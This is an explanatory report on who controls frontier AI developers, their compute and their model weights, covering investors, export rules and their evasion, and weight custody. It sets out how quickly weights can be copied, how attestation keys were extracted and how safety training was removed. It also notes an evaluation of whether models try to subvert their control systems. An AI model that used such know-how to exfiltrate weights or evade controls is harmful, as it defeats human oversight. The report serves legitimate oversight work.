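Some company records are closed or restricted. Several European countries limit access to their ownership registers, and China's register of beneficial owners, which opened in November 2024, is available only to state bodies and certain financial institutions. Chinese commercial databases that republish ordinary company records have also cut back access from abroad. In the Cayman Islands, where many funds and Chinese parent companies are based, the public cannot freely search for a company's owners.

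A regulator can ask a foreign fund for the missing facts, but the fund usually has no legal duty to reply. New York can put pressure on a developer that wants to operate there, but has little leverage over an investor in Doha with a 1% stake. In China, answering may be illegal, because the Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese shareholder could therefore refuse to answer even if it had nothing to hide.

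The practical approach is to put the duty on the developer. New York could require it to get a signed ownership statement from every state-linked investor and to report any that refuse. CFIUS has more power because it can recommend that the president force a foreign investor to sell. Neither approach would reveal pressure on individuals rather than companies.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer with access to the weights could receive such a request at home in Hangzhou, or through a relative there while working in California, and company records would not show it. But nationality is poor evidence of influence. Screening staff by passport would exclude many loyal researchers and miss an American open to bribery because they needed money. Security staff would do better to monitor what each person copies,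 regardless of nationality.

Democratic governments can also pressure developers. The US government can compel companies to prioritise defence orders, and it is a large customer of several developers. A foreign regulator that counted only Gulf or Chinese influence as state influence would miss the government with the most power over American laboratories.

### Whether passive state money buys influence

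The argument that state money is harmless starts with voting power. Anthropic's founders and its trust control the general vote and most board seats, so funds with stakes of 1% or 2% can decide almost nothing. The funds also have a financial reason to invest. MGX made a paper profit of $20 billion, and its stakes in three rivals look more like a bet on the whole industry than an attempt to steer one company. If a fund demanded something improper, a developer with many other willing investors could refuse.

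Critics object that an investor can have influence without votes. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for seeking Gulf investment but warned that the implied promise of money in later rounds could give investors "soft power". He proposed accepting only narrow financial investments and refusing if the investors asked for more. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the company's warnings about repressive regimes with its part-ownership by Abu Dhabi.

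Some investors also have ties to developers beyond their shares. *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026) reports that GIC describes its partnership with Anthropic as more than financial backing. GIC (2026) announced that it is a partner, alongside Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others, in a new company that will help businesses adopt Anthropic's technology. There is nothing improper about this, but it gives the fund regular business with Anthropic that would not be apparent from its 1% stake. MGX also invests in data centres, so a developer might one day want both its money and the use of its data centres.

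The argument that sovereign fund investment is harmless is strong on formal control but much weaker on future funding. No public evidence shows that a sovereign fund has changed a frontier developer's safety policy, but such influence would be hard to see from outside because it would mostly consist of things a company decided not to say or do. To look for it, an investigator could compare a developer's public positions on a country before and after that country's fund invested, and ask executives what they discussed with the fund between funding rounds.

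A state investor's leverage also depends on how much cash the developer has. Anthropic has plenty after its November listing, so for now it can risk displeasing a state investor. OpenAI was still raising money privately in 2026, and MGX co-led its largest round. A regulator with time to examine only one of these relationships should probably start with MGX and OpenAI, and request any side letters and a record of what information MGX receives before other investors.

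## Establishing who controls the computing power

Some shareholders in AI developers also pay for data centres, and a large data centre usually has several owners. One company may own the building and another the chips inside it, while a bank has a claim on both. A regulator that wants to know who could stop a training run, or use the chips for something else, has to look at each of these parties.

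### The parties to one data centre

| Party | What it can do | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the land and building | Inspect, usually after giving notice; end the lease after a serious breach | Deed in the county records; the building lease |
| Owner of the chips | Sell them, move them or rent them to someone else when the current contract allows | Invoices with serial numbers; the equipment lease |
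| Lender with security | Seize or disable the chips after a default, then sell them | Loan agreement; public financing statement |
| Operator | Switch off power, cooling or the network at any time, lawfully or not | Operating agreement; list of staff with access |
| Tenant | Decide which customers get which chips; suspend an account | Building lease; contracts with customers |
| Remote user | Choose what the chips compute | Cloud contract; login records |

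The operator can act fastest, but a lender may have the most power once a borrower misses a payment. After a default, American commercial law lets a secured lender take the equipment or disable it in place without going to court, if it can do so peacefully. Most lenders would rather keep the rent coming in, and some promise the borrower's tenant that it can stay as long as it pays. An official should ask for that promise in writing, because it determines whether the lender could cut off a developer that has done nothing wrong.

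Lenders usually file a financing statement, a short public notice of their claim on the borrower's assets. It names the borrower and describes those assets, but need not give the size of the loan. It may name only an agent bank acting for a group of lenders, who can sell their parts of the loan. Someone searching these notices may therefore learn that there is a claim on the chips without learning who would decide whether to enforce it.

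### The Stargate site in Abilene

The first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, is in Abilene, Texas. The companies involved announced some of the amounts below, and the Financial Times reported the loans and the chip purchase in May 2025.

| Layer | Who | Amount, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | Lancium, a Texas energy and land company | Not published |
| Buildings | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | $15 billion, including debt |
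| Main lender for the buildings | JPMorgan | More than $9 billion |
| Builder of the site | Crusoe | Not published |
| Tenant and buyer of the chips | Oracle | About $40 billion for some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips; a 15-year lease |
| Remote user | OpenAI | Pays Oracle for computing |

Under these terms, OpenAI owned neither the buildings nor the chips. Oracle owned the chips, which cost about $100,000 each and, in total, nearly three times as much as the buildings. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could presumably let another customer use the chips. JPMorgan's loans financed the buildings, so a default on those loans would not necessarily give the bank a claim on the chips.

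An official who wanted to identify the people in control would have to trace the ownership of each of these companies. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, owns about 40% of the company, so he is a more obvious person to ask about Abilene than most of OpenAI's shareholders.

### How leases move chips off a developer's books

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging $20 billion through a special-purpose vehicle to equip a data centre in Memphis. The structure works in four steps:

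1. Investors put up to $7.5 billion into the vehicle, and lenders add up to $12.5 billion.
2. The vehicle buys Nvidia chips and gives the lenders security over them.
3. xAI rents the chips for five years.
4. The rent repays the lenders and rewards the investors, who included Nvidia itself.

The chips and the debt belong to the vehicle, so neither appears as xAI's own. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips and choose who rents them next, but they would have no automatic claim on the rest of xAI. An official should therefore read the vehicle's operating agreement to see who manages it, and check whether the loan restricts who may rent the chips after a default.

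Leases are only partly "off the books". American accounting rules require a company that leases equipment for more than a year to record, when the lease begins, the right to use it as an asset and the future rent as a debt. Until then, a signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, if it is large enough.

Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). That is about ten times the reported cost of the chips for Abilene, though the total also covers infrastructure. Adding it to Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX could count some contracts twice. A regulator would need a list of sites showing who owns the chips at each one and when each lease starts.

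### Export rules based on headquarters

American export rules restrict advanced AI chips partly according to who owns the buyer. A seller needs a licence to supply any company, wherever it operates, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended this test on 19 November to companies that use chips over the internet without buying them.

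A licence is now necessary if a data centre will provide such a company with a "significant" amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,832, so the threshold is

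12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in New York's definition of a frontier developer. A Chinese company that stays below the 758-H100 threshold therefore can't train a frontier model at one site, but it might rent from several. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, but unrelated operators would each know only about their own part.

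Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting all the computing that goes into a project and treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Their proposal concerns AI regulation generally, but it would also close this gap if one office received every operator's figures.

The rule also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a Chinese-owned customer above the threshold, whoever owns or runs the site needs a licence, even if they bought the chips years ago for something else. Sites that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos on social media, are exempt. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some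 earlier arrangements were legal.

A headquarters is easy to look up, but a company can move it, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. The term "parent company" is also a problem because, read literally, a Singaporean company owned directly by a person in Beijing has no parent company. The rule partly addresses this by requiring data centres and chip sellers to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. That inquiry is wider than the licence test, so a data centre could find a Chinese owner and still be unsure whether it needed a licence.

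The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. This requirement is cruder but harder to evade, because officials can refuse a shipment without first finding a hidden owner.

### The 50% rule for affiliates

Another American test uses ownership percentages. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for controlled American goods, and since January 2025 it has included the Chinese developer Zhipu. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that for years the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore buy controlled goods through a new subsidiary.

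The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) tried to stop this by restricting any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. Like the Treasury's sanctions rule, it adds up the direct and indirect stakes of all listed entities and passes the restriction down from one affiliate to the next (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

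Suppose L and M are listed companies with stakes in a data-centre company that is not listed itself.

| Who owns the data-centre company | Ownership that counts | Does the restriction apply? |
|---|---|---|
| L 49%; an independent partner 51% | 49% | No |
| L 49%; M 1%; the partner 50% | 50% | Yes |
| L 49%; a fund friendly to L 2%; the partner 49% | 49% | No, though L and the fund have 51% of the votes |
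| A holding company 50%; the partner 50%. L owns half of the holding company | 50% | Yes, though L gets only 25% of the profits |

An owner with exactly 50% of a company could thus free it from the rule by selling a 1% stake to a friend. The remaining 49% would still draw some scrutiny. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a seller who knows of a listed owner must find out the exact percentage, or get a licence if it can't. Sellers should also take extra care over large minority stakes, but this is hard to enforce, and a seller who has confirmed a 49% stake has a good defence.

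The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Commerce Department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Fenwick explains that, during the suspension, the restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses, so even a wholly owned subsidiary can fall outside them. The headquarters test still applies to advanced chips, so the suspension alone does not allow a Chinese developer to buy them.

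### Chips that went through intermediaries

All these tests assume the buyer is buying for itself. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said they and others had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips over about eight months. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

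An ownership check on Hao Global would have correctly identified its owner, a Texas resident. A supplier would have had a better chance of catching the scheme by asking who was paying for the chips and demanding bank records.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer, is less settled. American officials have investigated whether its chips reached China, and no court has found that they did. The ownership trail is odd all the same:

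- It began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).
- Its parent, Swiftdata, gives a registered address that an interior design firm occupies, as Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found on visiting.
- It has seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced a financing link to the Chinese group Alibaba through two of the countries involved.
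- Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect it, through a web of companies, to past Chinese state investment.

This evidence does not prove diversion, since many honest companies use a registered address where they do no work, and a past investor may not have control now. But reporters assembled most of it from company records in the same month that the story became a scandal, and a supplier could have done the same before shipping. If Nvidia checked only Megaspeed or its immediate parent, it stopped too early, and it should also have asked who was financing the purchases.

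Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China.

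Huang was more guarded in his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That may well be true, but a company that asks few questions about who owns its customers can honestly believe they aren't diverting chips. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

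At Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's hearing before the Senate Banking Committee, chairman Tim Scott listed remote access alongside smuggling and foreign intermediaries as ways around the export rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also wanted to know how many chips had reached China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, examines what the hearing left unanswered.

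### Identifying cloud customers

People who rent chips through the cloud don't need to smuggle them, so the American government has also tried to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. An executive order from January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose such a rule, which it did in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to collect and check each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, IP addresses, and method and source of payment. They would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it.

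The identity checks had no computing threshold. A separate duty would have made providers report foreigners who used their services to train very large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 temporarily defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

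That definition lapsed with the Biden order, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised its proposal. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access directly, but the bill does not seem to have become law. For now the closest thing to a duty to identify cloud customers is the due diligence in the November rule, which applies because of the chips in the data centre.

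The 2024 proposal would have been useful mainly for the payment details. Its weakness was that the identity checks applied only to foreign customers. They would not have covered an American company, such as Hao Global, even if it rented chips on behalf of someone in Shenzhen.

### What physical checks can confirm

Counting chips is the simplest check. Suppose a customer has diverted a tenth of its chips. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a

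1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% have gone, the chance falls to 26%. The inspector should read the number from the working chip, since anyone can print a label.

American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The company says it cooperated, and has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Because Megaspeed pays the firm, the census would be more convincing if the officials chose the sample.

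Location checks can run more often than inspections. In one design, a server in a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back. The chip must therefore be within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, helps to detect smuggling.

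Power use roughly indicates how hard the chips are working. With servers and cooling included, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full load. An operator that claims to have that many at a site but never draws more than four megawatts there is either leaving most of them idle or doesn't have them. Large training runs also tend to cause sudden swings in power as thousands of chips start and stop together, whereas the power used to serve chatbot users rises and falls with the time of day. Power use can't give an exact count of operations because, as Casper and colleagues point out, different devices can use different amounts of power for the same computation.

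A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia through a local reseller would pass all of these checks, because the chips are present, in the right country and in use. Login records reveal more about the user, but the operator may see only the reseller's account, and the reseller may know only the company that pays it. The official then has to return to contracts and bank transfers to identify the user.

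A drill could help when documents don't show who controls the computing power. The regulator would ask a site to pause one customer's job for ten minutes and record whose permission each party sought first. If the technician had to call someone not named in any of the contracts, the regulator would know to interview that person next.

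## Establishing who controls the model weights

Pausing a data centre stops only the copies of a model that run there, so a regulator also has to find out where the other copies of the weights are and who can use them.

Copying weights is easy for someone who already has access to them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes

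8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Two servers with eight H100 chips each have enough memory to run the copy. They couldn't serve millions of customers, but they would be enough for a small group that wanted to strip out the safeguards and use the model itself.

### Separate powers over one model

Legal title means owning the weights as property. It is weaker than it sounds because courts have not settled whether copyright covers numbers that no human wrote. Developers rely mainly on contracts and on trade-secret law, which protects the weights only while they stay secret. A licence is permission to use the weights on stated terms. Possession means having the file, but a developer can encrypt it and give the decryption keys to somebody else. The authority to order the model's deployment or deletion may belong to an executive who has neither the file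 nor the keys.

Different parties can hold these powers, as with Anthropic's model, Claude. Customers can buy access to it from Anthropic or through cloud services, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry.

| Power | Anthropic | Amazon, through Bedrock | Microsoft, through Foundry as launched in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Yes | No | No |
| Licence | Needs none | To host the model and sell access | To sell access |
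| Possession of a copy | Yes | Yes, in accounts Anthropic cannot enter | Not through Foundry |
| Decryption keys | For its own copies | Presumably, because its servers must read the weights | Presumably none |
| Deployment | Chooses which models to offer, and where | Runs the model within the terms of its contract | Can list or delist the model |
| Deletion | Can delete its own copies, but must ask Amazon to delete Amazon's | Can delete its copy | Has nothing to delete |

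According to Amazon's documentation, once a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. This stops the developer from reading customers' prompts, but it also prevents Anthropic from inspecting Amazon's copy directly. Google runs Claude as a managed service on its own cloud, so the arrangement there is probably similar. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing. Anthropic has since committed to large purchases of Microsoft computing, so some copies may now be on Microsoft's machines, though in accounts that Anthropic controls.

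The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft much broader rights than a reseller would have. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the weights, until 2032, and to its confidential research until 2030 at the latest. The companies counted models built only for internal use as research, so Microsoft also had rights to some models that the public could not use.

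The companies have since loosened their relationship. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a rewritten agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By late July, Microsoft had also given up its exclusive access, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). Ending exclusivity lets OpenAI supply other cloud providers, but it does not by itself require Microsoft to return or delete anything. An official would need to read the current contract to learn when Microsoft's rights end and what it must then do with its copies.

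Microsoft has a stricter arrangement for its own MAI models. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that companies can license and adapt the weights but can run them only in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) adds that Microsoft does not publish the weights. The customer gets a licence but no file it can take elsewhere, and Microsoft can presumably switch the model off. Larkfield AI, the invented developer, cannot switch off the copy that its foreign licensee runs on its own servers. Since both arrangements are called licences, a regulator should always ask where the weights are stored.

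### What a regulator could check

| Check | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Where the developer believes its copies are | Copies the developer doesn't know about or leaves out |
| Register of key holders | Who is supposed to be able to decrypt each copy | Stolen keys; weights that someone has already decrypted |
| Approval by several people | That one employee cannot release the weights alone | Several employees who obey the same boss |
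| Access logs | Who opened or moved files on monitored systems | Unmonitored routes; administrators who can edit the logs |
| Hardware attestation | That a genuine chip loaded approved software | Copies on other chips; who gives the orders |
| Resident evaluators | Whether staff and records support the developer's account | Anything outside the agreed scope |

An inventory should include backups, fine-tuned versions and the checkpoints a developer saves during training. A popular model may be loaded on thousands of servers at once, so the inventory should record each location and who runs it rather than count every copy.

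A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can confirm that two copies are identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a failed match doesn't rule out that one copy was derived from the other. In January 2024 an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version, so its hash would not have matched the original's, but Mistral had also watermarked it. An accurate inventory of copies would have listed the customer's copy but not the one its employee posted.

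Developers can require several people to approve unlocking the weights by splitting the decryption key among them. Suppose any two of three people should be able to unlock the weights. The developer picks a straight line, such as y = 7 + 4x, and uses the height at which it crosses the vertical axis as the key, which here is 7. The three people receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two can draw the line and find the key, but one person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use far larger numbers, and a curve instead of a line when three or more people must agree.

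Splitting the key among three holders protects the weights from a rogue engineer but not from a chief executive who can dismiss all three. The register should therefore show whom each holder reports to. Larkfield could give its charitable trust a part of the key that every release requires, which would enforce the trust's formal veto technically. Even then, someone with deep access to a running server might copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

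Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set tiers of access to their most advanced internal systems according to what each person needs, possibly with security clearances. A register that followed those tiers would also show who could use a model without being able to copy it.

Logs are more useful if sending the weights out takes long enough for someone to notice and intervene. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. If such a limit were 10 megabits a second, a terabyte that takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second would take more than nine days. The limit would not stop someone with physical access from leaving with a drive.

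Hardware attestation lets a regulator check a chip remotely:

1. The regulator sends the chip a random number.
2. A protected part of the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. The regulator verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report. A developer can also set its systems to release the decryption key only to chips that pass, so a stolen encrypted file stays unreadable. But the method works only if nobody can extract the chip's own secret. In October 2025, American researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from machines with current Intel and AMD processors, and showed that this could undermine the reports of Nvidia chips too. They needed physical access,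 which a data centre's operator has.

New York's RAISE Act partly addresses control of model weights. According to the New York State Senate's text of the Act, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. A developer might argue that a model it already sells online is no longer unreleased, even though its weights are still secret. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would have no duty to report a theft until someone was hurt.

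An authorised transfer of model weights is not an incident. If the developer keeps title, the transfer also does not require an early renewal of New York's ownership statement, unless it materially changes the information in that statement. The 2023 federal order on AI also covered possession, and DIGIT could ask about it on its form.

### What resident evaluators can see

Evaluators who work inside a company can ask engineers where copies of the weights are and compare their answers with the inventory. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators in autumn 2026, mainly to assess risk and model behaviour rather than to trace weights.

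Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outsiders should see evidence it can't publish because the details could help malicious actors or competitors. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess.

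Redactions have already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could not discuss. An inventory of weights would be even more sensitive, because thieves could use it to locate the weights. A public report could probably disclose only that an evaluator had checked the inventory, and how.

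OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's promise to provide access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems where an assessment needs it. All three kinds of access would help someone trying to trace copies of the weights, but each group has a narrow task. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them.

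Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions of access. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report any refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although those may be the ones outsiders most need to know about. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release.

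The limits on talking to staff would be the biggest obstacle to tracing weights. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The person who knows about a forgotten backup of the weights is probably an infrastructure engineer, who has little reason to be on a list drawn up for a study of model behaviour.

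Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. That would be a good time to add a few questions about custody, such as how many people could export a complete model and when someone last tested the controls.

### Why nuclear accounting does not work for weights

Nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium by comparing a facility's records with what they can measure. For each period they calculate

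material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and has 89 kg left, 1 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, so inspectors have some idea of how large a discrepancy matters.

The same formula can't detect stolen weights. If a developer starts the month with ten copies, makes two more, deletes three and finds nine at the end, the formula gives zero. It would still give zero if an engineer had made an unrecorded copy and taken it home, because copying leaves the original in place. Plutonium accounting works because nobody can take plutonium without leaving less behind. Even one stolen copy of the weights matters, because one complete copy is all a thief needs.

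Nuclear inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits to detect movement, and those methods suit weights better. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them as they would plutonium. Time also helps, because a stolen model falls behind the frontier within months, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. The stolen model remains as capable of harm as it was on the day of the theft, but defenders may have better tools by then.

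### When custody changes hands

A merger may not move the weights. When SpaceX bought xAI, the same engineers could presumably still access the servers, but the people who could order a transfer of the weights now answered to a new parent company. After such a deal, an official should check whether the buyer's staff have received accounts on the seller's systems.

A company can also gain most of what it would get from a merger by licensing a developer's technology and hiring its staff. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot developer, reportedly paying about $650 million. Inflection survived as a company with the same investors, so its share register would have shown little change. Britain's competition authority still decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger, which it then cleared. A regulator that wants to catch such deals needs notice of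 any licence that includes weights, and of any sudden departure of the people who know how to use them.

In August 2024 Google licensed the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its founders. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it reported that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, but a court must still approve the sale. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says it will not transfer accounts and data belonging to under-18s.

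American bankruptcy law has special rules on selling personal data but none on selling model weights. The judge mainly considers whether the process and price are fair to creditors, and does not have to ask whether the buyer will keep any safety commitments. The buyer may not get exclusive rights to the technology, because bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee such as Google keep its licence. The Character.AI sale shows how cheaply a failed company's models might change hands, although Character.AI is not a frontier developer. A state that wanted safety conditions on such a sale would have to ask the court for them before the auction closed.

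Theft often starts with someone who has legitimate access. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta still owned the weights and its licence still banned commercial use, but it could no longer control who had a copy.

A government can gain control over a model without seizing its weights. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. If a government had a copy on its own classified network, the developer might be unable to see how officials used it or to shut it down. An official checking custody should therefore ask which copies run on networks that the developer's staff cannot access.

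Authorities can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. An inspector can watch a company erase a drive, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Authorities therefore require the company to certify the deletion and rely on penalties to deter a false certificate.

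### Open weights

A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download gives up practical control over that version. It can still choose whether to publish the next one, and it can attach a licence. Meta's licence for later Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Such terms may restrain a large company, but someone who downloads the model anonymously can ignore them.

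Withdrawing an open model after its release does not help much. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, then took it down within a day because they had missed a required safety test. Others had already downloaded it and soon reposted it. Safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

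The best open models are now close to the frontier. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka published a calculation that put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo, an American model from Amazon, about six months behind. Knowing who controls Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, can help a regulator predict whether the company will publish its next model, and with what safeguards. But it doesn't show who is running K3.1 Pro today, which even Moonshot doesn't know.

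Some people see this as an argument for open release. If everyone has the weights, no founder, trust or foreign investor can secretly take control of the model or withdraw it from people who depend on it. That is an advantage for users who worry about concentrated power. But nobody can stop a dangerous use by ordering the developer to act. A regulator would have to turn to the people who run the model and the companies that supply them with chips.

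### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover putting restricted models on servers abroad but would not cover giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. For example, a Chinese developer would need a licence to put a copy of a restricted model on a Jakarta bank's server, but not to sell the bank access to the model on a server in Shanghai.

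The test therefore depends on where the weights are rather than who uses the model. It would also give the Chinese government a say over copies held abroad, even without shares in the developer. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Officials in Beijing may soon know more about where some Chinese models are than officials in New York know about American ones. The United States came close to a similar rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped them in May, before companies had to comply.

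China's draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. But the exemption could encourage developers to publish their weights. A company that finds it hard to license one copy to the bank in Jakarta might find it easier to release the weights to everyone, and then neither the company nor Beijing could control how the bank used them.
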